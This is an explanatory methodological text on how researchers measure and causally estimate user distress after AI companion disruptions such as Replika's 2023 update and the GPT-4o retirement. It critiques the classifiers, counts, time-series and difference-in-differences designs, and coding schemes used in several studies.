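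Labeling errors can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 text-labeling tasks from published social science with 18 language models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the strongest models' labels led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, more often a missed difference than a false one. Those models are now at least a year old and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, but a model's accuracy explained only a small part of the risk. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were by far the most likely to be wrong. In their tests, 100 human labels used alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30 to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for error. However, a sample that small will miss many modest effects.

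*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) covers ways to account for labelling errors in the final statistics. Current practice is often looser. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) examined 50 measurements made with language models in eight leading journals. Eight of the measurements had no reported check, and 28 of the other 42 had only one kind. In 29 of the 50, the researchers never defined what they were measuring. That would be a serious gap in a study of distress, because whether anger at a company counts would depend on the model rather than on a stated definition.

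### The first Replika analysis

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 users. Of these posts, 3,072 were from before 3 February 2023 and 9,721 were from that day on. The shares and ratios below are calculated from their reported counts.

| Measure | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| All posts per day | 93.1 | 373.9 | 4.0 |
| Negative posts per day | 22.9 | 140.9 | 6.2 |
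| Negative share of posts | 24.6% | 37.7% | 1.5 |
| Positive posts per day | 24.0 | 60.1 | 2.5 |
| Positive share of posts | 25.8% | 16.1% | 0.6 |
| Posts mentioning "refund" | 3 | 321 | 107 |
| Share mentioning "refund" | 0.10% | 3.30% | 34 |

Before the update, positive and negative posts were about equally common. Afterwards there were more than twice as many negative ones, and the negative share stayed above its earlier level on all but one day for nearly a month. The negative share had not risen in the same weeks of 2022.

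Negative posts rose sixfold, but the total number of posts rose fourfold, and even positive posts more than doubled. The share of posts that were negative rose by about half, which is still a large change for a forum.

The emotion classifier gave a less clear result. Sadness was the most common emotion after the update, at 43 posts a day, but anger, fear and surprise each appeared in about 30 to 34, and the differences from sadness were not statistically significant. These counts alone don't show whether users were grieving or just in uproar.

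Reading the posts helped more. Two of the researchers read 100 random posts that the classifier had labelled sad, written by 98 people. They found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly. Of those 65, 60 tied the sadness to changes in the Replika, and 40 tied it to the total loss of the companion.

If those proportions held for all the sad posts after the update, about 17 posts a day would have described the loss of a companion, or just under 5% of all posts. The true number could be higher, because the check covered only posts labelled sad and would have missed grieving users whose posts were labelled "anger" or "fear". The two readers agreed almost perfectly, with alphas of 0.98 and 0.99, but both had co-written the study and knew what results to expect.

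They also read 100 posts related to serious mental-health effects such as depression. The writers explicitly mentioned their own struggles in 34 of these posts, blamed changes in the Replika in 32 and blamed its loss in 24. This check does not measure the accuracy of the mental-health word list, because the list picked out only 67 posts in the whole dataset and the 100 must have included others.

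### From 4 posts to 63

Those 67 posts show why it helps to report a rate as well as a count. Before the update, 4 posts contained a phrase from the mental-health list. After it, 63 did, almost 16 times as many. Because the "after" period was a week shorter, the number per day rose even more, about 20-fold.

The rates give a smaller increase:

- Before: 4 ÷ 3,072 = 0.13% of posts
- After: 63 ÷ 9,721 = 0.65% of posts
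- Ratio: 0.65 ÷ 0.13 = 5
- Absolute difference: 0.65 − 0.13 = 0.52 percentage points, or about 5 more posts in every 1,000

If the rate had stayed at 0.13%, the 9,721 later posts would still have included about 13 mental-health mentions, because there were more posts. Reporting only the rise from 4 to 63 mentions would therefore overstate the increase in distress.

The count of 63 is still useful to a moderator who wants to know how many people might need help that month. For a researcher asking whether the forum's tone changed, the fivefold ratio is the better figure, but the absolute difference puts it in perspective, since more than 99% of posts contained none of these phrases even after the update.

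The ratio is also uncertain because it is based on only four posts. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 2 to well over 10. Even this wide range assumes that posts are independent, which they are not when a forum is in uproar.

### Replika and ChatGPT compared

De Freitas's team published a larger analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. Boles reports that it covers 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums, written in the 30 days before and after Replika's February 2023 update and the release of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT.

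Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common on both forums. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), compared with the GPT-5 release, the Replika update drew more sadness, more language suggesting poor mental health and more statements that the companion's persona was completely gone. On both forums, people who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to use language suggesting poor mental health and to long for the old version.

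The bigger rise for Replika is consistent with people using the app for intimacy. It does not show that a person attached to GPT-4o suffered less than a person attached to a Replika, because many people on the ChatGPT forums had no bond with the model and their posts lower the average.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues provide an independent check on the ChatGPT result. With a different classifier and a longer window, they found that the negative share rose by 10.3 percentage points after GPT-5, compared with 13 in the Harvard analysis. The positive share fell by 3.5 points. They also found more complaints about removed features and worse performance, so many of the people behind the rise were annoyed rather than grieving. After GPT-5.1 came out that November, the negative share fell by 4.3 points.

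Boles also reports that mental-health terms such as "depressed", "suicide" or "can't cope" appeared in about 20% of the Replika posts that expressed attachment-related loss, and in about 15% of the ChatGPT ones. The 20% can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.65%, because the 0.65% is a share of all posts, while the 20% is a share of posts already selected for expressing loss. If 3% of all Replika posts expressed such a loss, for example, 20% of those would be 0.6% of all posts, almost the same as the first figure. The terms counted may also differ between the two analyses. The 20% also has no "before" figure, so it shows how often loss and mental-health language occur together, not how much either increased.

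The difference in Replika's starting level is harder to explain. Both analyses put the share of negative posts at about 38% after the update, but the first puts it at 24.6% before the update and the second at 13%. The slightly different date ranges are unlikely to be the reason. Dropping the first three days of January would remove about 280 posts at the average rate, but reaching 13% would require removing nearly 400 negative posts.

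A different classifier is one possible explanation, particularly if it treats mild grumbling as neutral. The team may also have chosen different forums, cleaned the posts differently, or left out some of the days in January when the filters were already appearing. Both versions show that the forum became much more negative, but the rise is 13 points in one and 25 in the other, so neither is a reliable guide to the exact size of the change.

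### What the numbers can miss

In the first Replika analysis, "joyful" posts increased after the update, which surprised the researchers. When they read the posts, they found jokes, irony, tricks for getting round the filters, declarations of loyalty and fond memories of the old companion. Some posts were misclassified. A user who jokes about his Replika's stilted new replies may be miserable, but the classifier labels his post "joyful".

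Measurements can also find distress where there is none. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which sorted Japanese and English comments after the GPT-5 release, quotes a user who had once set off a warning in ChatGPT and feared a ban. The user typed "farewell, thank you for everything", nothing happened, and the user and ChatGPT "laughed together at the false alarm". A word list for grief would probably count that comment. Some posts may also contain AI-written text, and a classifier would score a chatbot's sad words as the user's own feeling.

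Measuring the share of posts that express distress corrects for a busier forum, but not for upset people posting more than everyone else. Suppose 100 people each post once a week and ten of them are unhappy, so 10% of posts are unhappy. If the company then changes something and those ten people post five times each while the other 90 carry on as before, 50 of 140 posts are unhappy, or 36%, even though the number of unhappy people hasn't changed. Counting people as well as posts would reveal this. It would also help with the statistics, because the usual tests assume that posts are independent. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that their posts were not independent, since the same users post repeatedly and discussion comes in bursts.

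News coverage brings in newcomers, some of whom come to gawk or argue, so the group posting in late February differs from the group that posted in January. One remedy is to follow only accounts that were active before the change, but this excludes people who had read the forum for years without posting, then wrote their first post because they were hurt. It makes sense to report the results both with and without this restriction.

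Researchers can also track the same people's posts outside the forum. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a study of nearly 2,000 Replika users that compared their public Reddit activity in the year before and the year after they first mentioned using the app. The study looked at people taking up a companion, but the same approach would work for a disruption. If someone's posts about football or cooking also turn gloomy, the distress has probably spread beyond the argument about the app.

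Deleted posts also leave a gap in the data. Rahimzadeh and colleagues started with 849,603 posts and had to drop about 181,000, roughly one in five, because users had deleted them or moderators had removed them. If people delete their rawest posts once they feel better, or moderators remove the angriest ones, the reaction will look milder than it was. Researchers can at least check whether the share of missing posts changed after the event. Archives that copy posts soon after they appear preserve more of them, but using these archives means reading posts that some users later tried to withdraw.

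None of these measures can diagnose anyone. A post that mentions "depression" may say that the Replika helped with it. "This update gave me PTSD" is usually exaggeration, and a word list could have counted the suicide hotlines that moderators posted on the Replika forum as signs of distress. A classifier trained on r/depression detects writing that resembles posts there, whose writers may or may not have depression. These measures also miss anyone in real danger who posts nothing. De Freitas told Boles that his team's research captures only linguistic markers, not clinical assessments, and Do and colleagues say much the same about theirs.

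## Estimating how much the change itself caused

Some people would have written sad posts in the week after a change anyway, so even a perfect count of those posts would not show how many the change caused. To find the effect, researchers need to subtract the number that users would have written if the company had changed nothing, which statisticians call the counterfactual. Nobody can observe this number, so researchers estimate it from the forum's past, a comparison group, or both. The size of the estimated effect depends heavily on how they do this.

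### Projecting the earlier trend

In an interrupted time series, researchers fit a line through the days before an event and extend it past the event. The effect is the gap between that line and what people actually wrote. A common form of the equation is:

yₜ = α + βt + λxₜ + θDₜ + ψtDₜ + eₜ

- yₜ is the outcome on day t, such as the percentage of posts that are sad. Day 0 is the day of the event.
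- α is the level that the earlier trend predicts for day 0.
- β is the trend before the event, in points per day.
- xₜ is a control series, which records how far a comparison forum is from its own usual level that day. λ is how strongly the two forums tend to move together.
- Dₜ is 0 before the event and 1 from day 0 onwards.
- θ is the jump at the event.
- ψ is the change in slope afterwards. If θ is positive and ψ is negative, the effect is fading.
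- eₜ is the day-to-day scatter that nothing else in the equation explains.

In an invented example, the share of sad posts on a companion forum has been rising by 0.02 percentage points a day and would have reached 10% on day 0. The company then removes a companion. In the same week a famous actor dies, and the share of sad posts on a comparison forum about films is 2 points above normal. In the past, each extra point on the film forum has gone with half a point on the companion forum, so λ is 0.5.

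| Day | Trend alone | Added for the film forum | Expected | Observed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.0 | 11.0% | 16.0% | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 10.1% | 0.5 | 10.6% | 14.1% | 3.5 points |
| 10 | 10.2% | 0.0 | 10.2% | 12.2% | 2.0 points |

The jump θ is 5 points, and the effect shrinks by 0.3 points a day, so ψ is −0.3. At that rate, the effect would be gone after about 17 days. Comparing day 0 with the average of the previous 90 days, 9.1%, would have given a jump of 6.9 points. The extra 1.9 points come from the upward drift and the actor's death.

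Real data are much noisier, so the software chooses the values of θ and ψ that best fit all the days together. The result also depends on whether the earlier trend was roughly straight and would have continued without the change. If a forum was already calming down after an earlier dispute, a straight line through those months would predict too little distress after the event, and the estimated effect would be too large.

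### Subtracting a comparison

Difference-in-differences is simpler to calculate. Researchers take the change in the affected group and subtract the change over the same interval in a comparison group or period. De Freitas and colleagues did this for Replika's removal of erotic role play, using the daily shares of negative and positive posts. They compared about a month before and after 3 February 2023 with the same weeks of 2022 and with the weeks around another app update, "Ask Replika", on 15 June 2023.

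| Share of posts | Comparison | Change around the removal | Change in the comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Same weeks of 2022 | +0.11 | −0.01 | +0.12 |
| Negative | "Ask Replika" | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.15 |
| Positive | Same weeks of 2022 | −0.09 | +0.04 | −0.13 |
| Positive | "Ask Replika" | −0.09 | +0.03 | −0.12 |

The negative share rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, so the estimate is 12 points. The 11-point rise is slightly smaller than the rise in the pooled posts because averaging daily shares weights quiet and busy days equally.

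The comparison with 2022 makes the time of year an unlikely explanation. If Replika users always grew gloomier in February, the forum should have become more negative in February 2022 too. The forum became slightly less negative after the "Ask Replika" update, which is evidence against another explanation, that any update sets off a wave of complaints.

Both comparisons rely on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that without the removal, the forum would have changed in February 2023 by as much as it did in the comparison period. This is fairly plausible for 2022, although the two periods fall on either side of ChatGPT's release and the forum may have had rather different members. It is less plausible for June, because Luka had restored the old version for existing users in late March and the forum may still have been recovering in May and June. If so, part of the 4-point fall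 was recovery from the removal, and subtracting it makes the 15-point estimate too high. The 12-point estimate is probably more reliable.

Neither comparison rules out the effects of other things that happened only in February 2023. The Italian order was in the news, journalists were writing about the forum, and newcomers were arriving. Luka may also have adjusted its filters several times after the first change, in which case the estimate covers a month of changes rather than a single change.

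The test statistics make the result look more certain than it is. From the reported figures, a 95% confidence interval for the 12 points would run from about 8 to 16. But that calculation treats the 26 days as independent, when an angry thread on Monday affects what people post on Tuesday. It also can't account for how much two ordinary Februaries differ, because there is only one comparison year. Researchers could judge the uncertainty better by repeating the calculation for dozens of dates on which nothing happened. If jumps of 12 points turned up regularly, the Replika result would mean little. That seems unlikely, because the Replika figure was far above normal on nearly every day that month.

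De Freitas and colleagues say that this part of their work can't establish causation, and they later ran experiments. Still, the comparisons leave fairly few explanations for the rise that don't involve the removal or the uproar about it.

### Nineteen disruptions in one model

Because a result from a single event could be a fluke, Do and colleagues estimated the effects of 19 events from their catalogue together, using posts from 44 Reddit forums in the 90 days before each event and the 14 days after.

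They began with six outcomes: anxiety, stress, depression, suicidal expression, loneliness and grief. For each of the first five, they calculated the daily share of posts and comments that their classifiers flagged. They recorded grief as two daily averages, the pleasantness and the emotional intensity of grief-related words, so the analysis has seven series.

They then converted the shares to log-odds. The odds are the number of flagged posts divided by the number of unflagged ones. Taking the logarithm lets a model compare forums where a problem is rare with forums where it is common. An increase of 0.1 on this scale multiplies the odds by about 1.1, whatever the starting level.

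For each event, Do and colleagues fitted an equation like the one above, with three control forums. r/movies reflects the general mood online, and r/mentalhealth reflects outside events that make people talk about their mental health. r/alexa covers a talking device that few people use as a companion. Difference-in-differences subtracts the whole change in the comparison group, which assumes that λ is 1. Do and colleagues instead estimated from the data how closely each companion forum had followed each control.

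Upset companion users may also post on r/mentalhealth. The control would then rise because of the event, and the model would underestimate the event's effect. But r/mentalhealth had 2.9 million posts and comments in the periods studied, so a few hundred extra would hardly matter.

Do and colleagues then used partial pooling. They assumed that the 19 jumps differ but come from a common distribution, which the model estimates along with the jumps. This pulls each event's estimate towards the average, most strongly where the data are noisy, so an unusual week on a small app's forum can't dominate the result. The model also lets events on the same platform share a baseline, because a forum such as Character.AI's has its own usual level of negative emotion.

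Finally, they let the size of the jump and the later change in slope depend on their four high-or-low risk ratings: how much of the relationship the change cut off, whether it hit a vulnerable group, whether the company communicated it badly, and whether the company failed to help users through it. The model estimates the difference each rating makes while holding the other three constant.

This produces 70 estimates, because each of the seven series has an average effect and four risk effects on both the jump and the slope. With so many, some will look impressive by chance. Do and colleagues therefore kept only effects whose direction was reasonably certain, with a cut-off chosen so that no more than about 5% of those kept should have the wrong sign. They kept 22, so we would expect about one to have the wrong sign. The usual rule, which requires a 95% interval that excludes zero, is stricter,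 and only seven of the 22 meet it.

### How large the effects were

The table shows the immediate jumps, with 95% intervals in brackets. Percentages are changes in the odds, converted from the published coefficients. SD means standard deviations of the series before the event. A dash means Do and colleagues did not retain the effect.

| Language | Average event | Extra if more of the relationship was cut off | Extra if the company gave no transition support |
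|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10% (0 to 21) | – | – |
| Stress | +6% (0 to 12) | +12% (−1 to 28) | – |
| Suicidal expression | +12% (−1 to 25) | +46% (10 to 91) | – |
| Depression | – | +10% (−1 to 21) | +8% (−3 to 19) |
| Loneliness | – | +35% (3 to 77) | +49% (7 to 108) |
| Grief, intensity | +0.23 SD (−0.13 to 0.58) | +0.60 SD (−0.19 to 1.42) | – |
| Grief, pleasantness | – | +0.57 SD (−0.25 to 1.36) | −0.66 SD (−1.62 to 0.21) |

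The average effects are small and uncertain. If a classifier flagged 2% of a forum's posts as suicidal before a change, a 12% rise in the odds would bring that to about 2.2%, or two more posts in every thousand. The intervals for anxiety and stress barely exclude zero, and the interval for suicidal expression includes a slight decrease.

The differences between events are larger and more informative. Suicidal expression rose much more when a change removed or restricted something users relied on for the relationship. The 46% figure compares these changes with milder ones, not with the forum's normal level. If the 19 events had the same mix as the full catalogue, where 22 of 30 rated high, the model's figures imply a rise of about 23% after a severe change and a fall of about 15% after a mild one. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that anyone felt better. After a clumsy model update, complaints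 about repetitive replies fill the forum, so every other kind of post becomes a smaller share of the total.

People who had lost more of the relationship showed more distress, which fits attachment theory reasonably well. We would also expect this if users were simply angrier about losing more of a product, but that anger wouldn't obviously make them write about loneliness.

The finding about transition support is the most practical, since a company can nearly always let users export their chats or keep the old model for a while. But nobody assigned the support at random, so companies that offer it may also handle users better in other ways. Only eight of the 30 events in the catalogue had any transition support.

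Do and colleagues found no reliable average rise in depression or loneliness, the two problems people most often associate with AI companions. Vulnerable groups showed no larger reaction than other users on any of the seven series. This is weak evidence that these groups are safe, because the catalogue has only nine events involving them and forums are a poor place to look for them. The children aged five to ten who lost their Moxie robots do not post on Reddit, and when Character.AI restricted teenagers, adults were also writing on the same forums.

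Poor communication made no reliable difference to the immediate jump in any series. Afterwards, the odds of depressive language rose about 1.4% more per day where communication was poor, which would add up to a difference of roughly 20% over two weeks, but the interval for that estimate also includes zero.

### How long the effects lasted

On average, only stress reliably declined after the jump, by about 0.4% a day. At that rate, a 6% rise would take around 15 days to disappear, slightly longer than the period the study covered. For anxiety and suicidal expression, Do and colleagues found no reliable average change in slope in either direction. Those increases may have faded too slowly to detect in two weeks, or not at all.

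Severe changes produced a sharper peak and a quicker decline. The additional depressive language after these changes would have disappeared in about a week, and the additional stress in 12 days. Where companies gave no support, the additional loneliness would have disappeared in about ten days. These estimates assume a linear decline and rest on only two weeks of data per event.

Distress can also decline on a forum without users recovering. Some users presumably felt better or found another companion, and others stopped posting. In some cases the company restored the old version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o soon after removing it in August 2025. The statistical model has a single start date for each event and no term for a reversal, so it counts any relief that followed a restoration as natural fading.

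### Service outages

When a companion app breaks down for a few hours, users lose contact with their companions and then get them back unchanged. The company doesn't plan the timing, and the same forum may go through several outages in a year. Researchers can check whether distress rises with each outage and falls when service returns, a pattern that would be hard to explain by coincidence. Studying outages also avoids the long argument about whether the companion that came back is the same one.

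The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked the number of posts, and whether they were positive or negative, over several days on the Character.AI Reddit forum, which had about 2.5 million users. When the service was running normally, there were about 33 posts an hour. During one outage, on 10 June, posting rose to more than 30 times the hourly average, or roughly 1,000 posts in an hour. Negative posts also spiked during outages.

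Many of the posts described something like withdrawal. People wrote that they were anxious, depressed or restless, sleeping badly, or neglecting their responsibilities. Others asked fellow users for support. The institute says "large numbers" of posts were of this kind but gives no count or share, so they could have been a small or large part of the surge.

The size of the surge is weak evidence of attachment. When any popular website goes down, people rush to a forum to ask whether others have the same problem, and users who would normally be chatting to a character have spare time to post. The share of posts describing distress would be more useful, particularly if compared with the same share on a game or video service's forum during its own outage. Subtracting the change in the second share from the change in the first would remove the ordinary annoyance of a broken app.

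Outages are not quite random either, because servers tend to fail when many people are using them. This is perhaps late on a Sunday evening, when users may be lonelier than usual. Researchers can allow for this by comparing each outage with the same day and hour in other weeks.

An outage can show how people react to a short separation they expect to end, but it shows little about grief. A teenager who can't sleep because Character.AI is down may be attached to one character or have a strong habit, and a few anxious hours don't predict how he would cope if the character disappeared for good.

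### Taking up a companion

Studies of disruptions estimate how much losing a companion harms people who already have a bond with it. If people's posts become more distressed after the loss, that doesn't show the companion had been good for them. A smoker who runs out of cigarettes feels worse for several days, but this isn't evidence that smoking had improved his mood. Finding out whether the companion had helped requires evidence from when people start using one.

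Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, searched r/replika for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and found 3,451. They used the date of each person's first post or comment in any Replika forum as the starting date, then collected everything that person wrote on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

The researchers compared these people with three other groups: people who posted on forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about voice assistants, and general Reddit users. The general users had no starting date, so the researchers gave each an artificial one drawn from the same distribution of dates.

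To make the groups comparable, the researchers used each person's posting habits, vocabulary and earlier signs of distress to estimate how likely they were to be a Replika user. They divided the scale of likelihood into 100 equal bands and compared people within each band. They dropped people with extreme scores and bands with too few people to compare, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group, spread across 70 bands. The largest gap between the groups on any of these characteristics was 0.42 standard deviations before matching and 0.23 afterwards, just inside the usual limit of 0.25.

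The difference-in-differences calculation showed more distress among Replika users after the starting date. The share of their posts with suicidal language rose 0.6 to 1.4 percentage points more than in the other groups. The additional rise was 0.4 to 0.6 points for loneliness and 1.3 to 1.8 points for depression. Replika users also wrote more about other people and relationships.

A second calculation compared average outcomes between the matched groups. For suicidal language and loneliness, it gave the same results as the first in comparisons with all three groups. For anxiety, it put Replika users 20% lower than voice-assistant users, whereas the first calculation had shown no significant difference, so the anxiety finding depends on the method.

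The main difficulty is that these people chose when to start. According to Aalto University, where several of the researchers work, people interviewed for the study often said they had turned to an AI companion during loneliness, grief or the breakdown of a relationship. A man whose wife leaves him in March might join a Replika forum in April and write despairing posts all summer. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences between him and other people, such as a gloomy temperament, but not the effect of the separation, which came at almost the same time as the companion. Matching on the previous year's posts helps only if he had already written about his marriage. Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by looking at smoothed graphs of the year before, but smoothing could easily hide a sudden crisis in the last few weeks.

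The starting date is also uncertain, because people may use Replika for months before they post about it. The result includes their posts on the Replika forums, and someone who joins a forum where people discuss loneliness will use the word more often, even if they are no lonelier than before.

The disruption of 2023 may also have distorted this study's starting dates. Yuan and colleagues drew their users from 47,923 posts written on r/replika between January 2023 and February 2025. De Freitas and colleagues counted 9,721 posts on Replika forums in the 26 days after the removal alone. If most of those were on r/replika, about a fifth of the posts in the larger sample come from those weeks. Some people must have posted for the first time because Luka had just changed their companion, and the study would record them as taking up a companion in the week they felt they had lost one. Repeating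 the analysis without users whose starting date fell in February or March 2023 would show how much this matters.

Aalto University describes the work as one of the first causal, long-term studies of its kind. Yuan and colleagues are more cautious in the paper, writing that it can't establish "true causality". We can reasonably conclude that people who begin posting about a Replika are, on average, having a worse year than similar people who don't, but whether the Replika is making it worse remains unclear. Disruptions make cause and effect easier to separate because the company chooses the date, independently of events in a user's life such as a divorce.

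### Warnings, faults and newcomers

A company's choice of date helps only if users don't react before it. Suppose a company announces a closure two weeks ahead, and the share of sad posts rises by 3 points that day and by another 2 points when the service closes. The full effect is 5 points. A model with a single jump on the day of closure would give an estimate of at most 2 points, and probably less, because the higher share of sad posts in the two weeks before closure tilts the fitted trend upwards. Researchers can avoid this by adding a separate jump for the announcement. Do and colleagues had only one date per event and recommend using several in future.

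Good notice moves some distress to before the official date, so events with notice should show a smaller jump at that date even if users suffer just as much in total. This biased the study towards finding that notice helps, yet it found no reliable difference in the jump. The study covers too few events to prove that notice is useless, but it offers little support for the idea that a warning alone reduces distress.

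A baseline period can also contain an earlier disruption. For example, the 90 days before OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations to other models include the removal and return of GPT-4o, so they were not a normal period for people attached to that model.

Product faults are harder to handle. Companies often change several things at once, and a new model may be slow, forgetful or buggy in its first week. An interrupted time series attributes everything that starts on day 0 to the event. Control forums don't help, because people on r/movies don't encounter the bug. The best remedy is to compare users of the same app who all had the fault, but only some of whom lost their companion. Character.AI's removal of copyrighted characters might allow such a comparison.

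Newcomers drawn by news coverage also make the projection less reliable, because a trend line fitted to the old membership predicts the behaviour of people who may have left or may now post much less. The Replika comparison with 2022 has this weakness across a whole year.

### Few events, and averages of forums

Although Do and colleagues analysed 7.1 million posts and comments, their conclusions about what makes a disruption worse depend on 19 events. More posts make the estimate for each event more precise, but they don't add events. Suppose five of the 19 companies offered support and 14 did not. If one of the 14 was Replika in February 2023, when its forum was unusually angry, that event alone could account for much of the difference between the two groups. Researchers can test this by leaving out one event at a time and checking whether the result holds. High ratings on different risks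 also tend to occur together. Every change that narrowed what users could talk about rated high both for cutting off part of the relationship and for poor communication, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of each separately.

The intervals may also be too narrow because the published equation has no term for the way one day's mood carries over into the next. If bad days come in runs, 14 days contain less information than 14 independent days would, and results close to zero, such as those for average anxiety and stress, become less certain.

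Every figure from these 19 events describes a forum rather than a person. If a classifier flags 200 of a forum's 10,000 daily posts as suicidal, the average effect would add a little over 20 flagged posts a day. Those could come from 20 people, from four who post often, or from people who already felt that way and now had a thread in which to say so. The 46% figure likewise doesn't mean that someone who loses a companion becomes 46% more likely to consider suicide.

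Researchers would have to follow individual accounts to tell these cases apart. Do and colleagues used only daily totals for whole communities, partly to protect the privacy of people who were writing for one another, not for researchers.

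## Telling attachment, dependence and dissatisfaction apart

Even if researchers could trace every angry post to one person, they would still have to work out what that person had lost. Here is an invented post from the week in August 2025 when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5:

> I've paid for Plus for two years, and you deleted the only one who got me through my divorce. My lesson plans are a mess, GPT-5 writes like a tax form, and nobody asked us. I haven't slept since Thursday. Give him back or give me a refund.

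A sentiment classifier would label this post negative, and an emotion classifier would probably label it angry. Both labels would be correct, but they would leave out that the writer is grieving for a companion, has a broken work routine, dislikes the new product, wants money back and resents having had no say. Another user could write an equally angry post for only one of these reasons. Researchers will overestimate attachment if they count all such posts as grief, and miss it if they treat them all as customer complaints.

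### A scheme for coding posts

The scheme below separates six things a post may express. The last column can help classify unclear posts, because people who have lost different things would accept different remedies.

| Code | What the post must contain | What is not enough | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Grief or longing for one particular AI, or attempts to get it back | Praise for its style, or "I miss 4o" with no explanation | The same companion |
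| Emotional dependence | Harm to daily life from using the AI or being without it, or failed attempts to cut down | Heavy use, or a few bad nights | Help with daily life; getting the AI back may prolong the problem |
| Practical reliance | A task or routine that no longer works | Saying the AI was useful | An equally good tool |
| Product dissatisfaction | A specific fault in the new version | Saying it "feels different" | A better product |
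| Lost purchase | Something the user paid for and no longer gets | Mentioning a subscription | A refund |
| Denied choice | An objection to the lack of notice, consent or options | Anger at the company | Fair notice, or a choice of models |

Some of these exclusions follow Wu's codebook for posts in the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Wu does not count "I miss 4o" as a reason for keeping the model, or "No 4o, no subscription" as an argument about fair treatment. Strict rules like these exclude posts from grieving people who write only a few words, so the share of posts coded as attachment is a minimum estimate.

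A post can have several codes, and coders decide on each one separately, using what the writer says and ignoring hashtags. In the invented post, "the only one who got me through my divorce" and "give him back" show attachment to one AI. The lesson plans show practical reliance, the tax form shows dissatisfaction with GPT-5, the refund shows a lost purchase, and "nobody asked us" shows denied choice.

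The lack of sleep is harder to code, because people often sleep badly for a few nights after a loss and the writer doesn't mention how they slept before. A careful coder would mark dependence as unclear. The dependence code would apply if the writer had been missing work for months to talk to the AI.

### What the campaigners wrote

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the 1,482 English posts that 381 accounts made on X with the hashtag #keep4o from 6 to 14 August 2025, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o and then restored it. Two researchers read every post and applied ten codes.

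About 27% of posts expressed what Lai calls relational attachment. One user wrote of a companion, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." About 13% expressed practical reliance, which Lai calls "instrumental dependency". One creative professional called the loss "a huge blow to business". About 6% of posts expressed both, and 59% had none of the ten codes.

The 13% probably overstates practical reliance. Only 55 posts, under 4% of the total, were coded for productivity, and only one was coded for relying on AI to make decisions. Most of the rest must come from the "personal relevance" code, which covers people who felt respected, validated or understood. Those feelings seem closer to a bond than to a work routine.

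The attachment figure may be too low. Lai counts 402 posts under this theme, but one code that the codebook lists under it, for treating the AI as more than a tool, was applied to 489 posts. The theme total must therefore exclude that code. Including it would bring the share of relational posts to at least 33%.

Lai's coders agreed very well by one statistic (0.93) but only moderately by Krippendorff's alpha (about 0.51). The two differ because most codes are rare, so the coders agreed mainly by leaving them blank. Also, 28% of the posts came from ten accounts, so the sample depends heavily on a few enthusiasts.

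Lai argues that taking away users' choice turned private complaints into a protest about rights. Psychologists call people's tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom "reactance". To test this argument, Lai used separate word lists to identify language about lost choice, rights and relationships. Of the 72 posts that explicitly mentioned losing a choice, 31% also used the language of rights, compared with 15% of the rest. Among the 31 posts with words such as "forced", the figure was 52%. Relationship language was about equally common whether or not a post mentioned lost choice.

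This suggests that denied choice is a distinct grievance and should be coded separately. The evidence that it drove the protest is much weaker. Everyone in the sample had already joined the campaign by using its hashtag, so the study can't compare them with disappointed users who kept quiet. The word lists also seem to overlap. Lai gives "removed without consent" as an example of lost choice and "consent" as an example of rights language, so one phrase could count as both.

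The list for lost choice also missed most of the relevant posts. Lai's accuracy figures imply that human readers found lost choice in about 45% of posts, while the list flagged it in under 6%. Repeating the test with Lai's existing human labels would be more informative.

### A larger count of reasons and demands

Wu analysed 61,846 original #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts, in 38 languages. The posts date from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that includes GPT-4o's final retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to code them. GPT-4o mini classified 57,419 posts as having enough content to code, then labelled each of those by its main theme, any reason given for keeping GPT-4o, and any demand.

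| What Wu coded | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Main theme, among all 57,419 posts | OpenAI's response and users' trust in it | 15.3% |
| | Experiences with GPT-4o | 14.9% |
| | The campaign itself | 10.9% |
| | User rights and AI governance | 9.7% |
| | What was special about GPT-4o | 9.5% |
| Reason, among the 22,879 posts that gave one | Trust and a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| | Style and quality of replies | 30.6% |
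| | Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| | No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| | Public value and ethics | 25.2% |
| | Personal support and shared history | 11.4% |
| Demand, among the 27,560 posts that made one | Accountability from OpenAI | 46.3% |
| | Restored or continued access | 42.1% |
| | An end to interference with the model's behaviour | 20.8% |
| | User control over the choice of model | 19.8% |
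| | Compensation or other redress | 1.1% |

A relationship with the AI was the most common reason given for keeping the model, but 63% of the posts that gave a reason didn't mention a relationship. About 15% of all codable posts gave this reason, well below Lai's 27%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Wu counted a relationship only when the writer gave it as a reason for keeping the model, and most posts gave no reason.

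Hardly any of these campaigners asked for compensation, so losing something they had paid for may have mattered little to them. About a third of the posts that appealed to users' rights gave no other reason. Practical and emotional reasons were harder to separate. Among posts that mentioned personal support or a history of working together, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship. A coding scheme that allowed only one category per post would hide this overlap.

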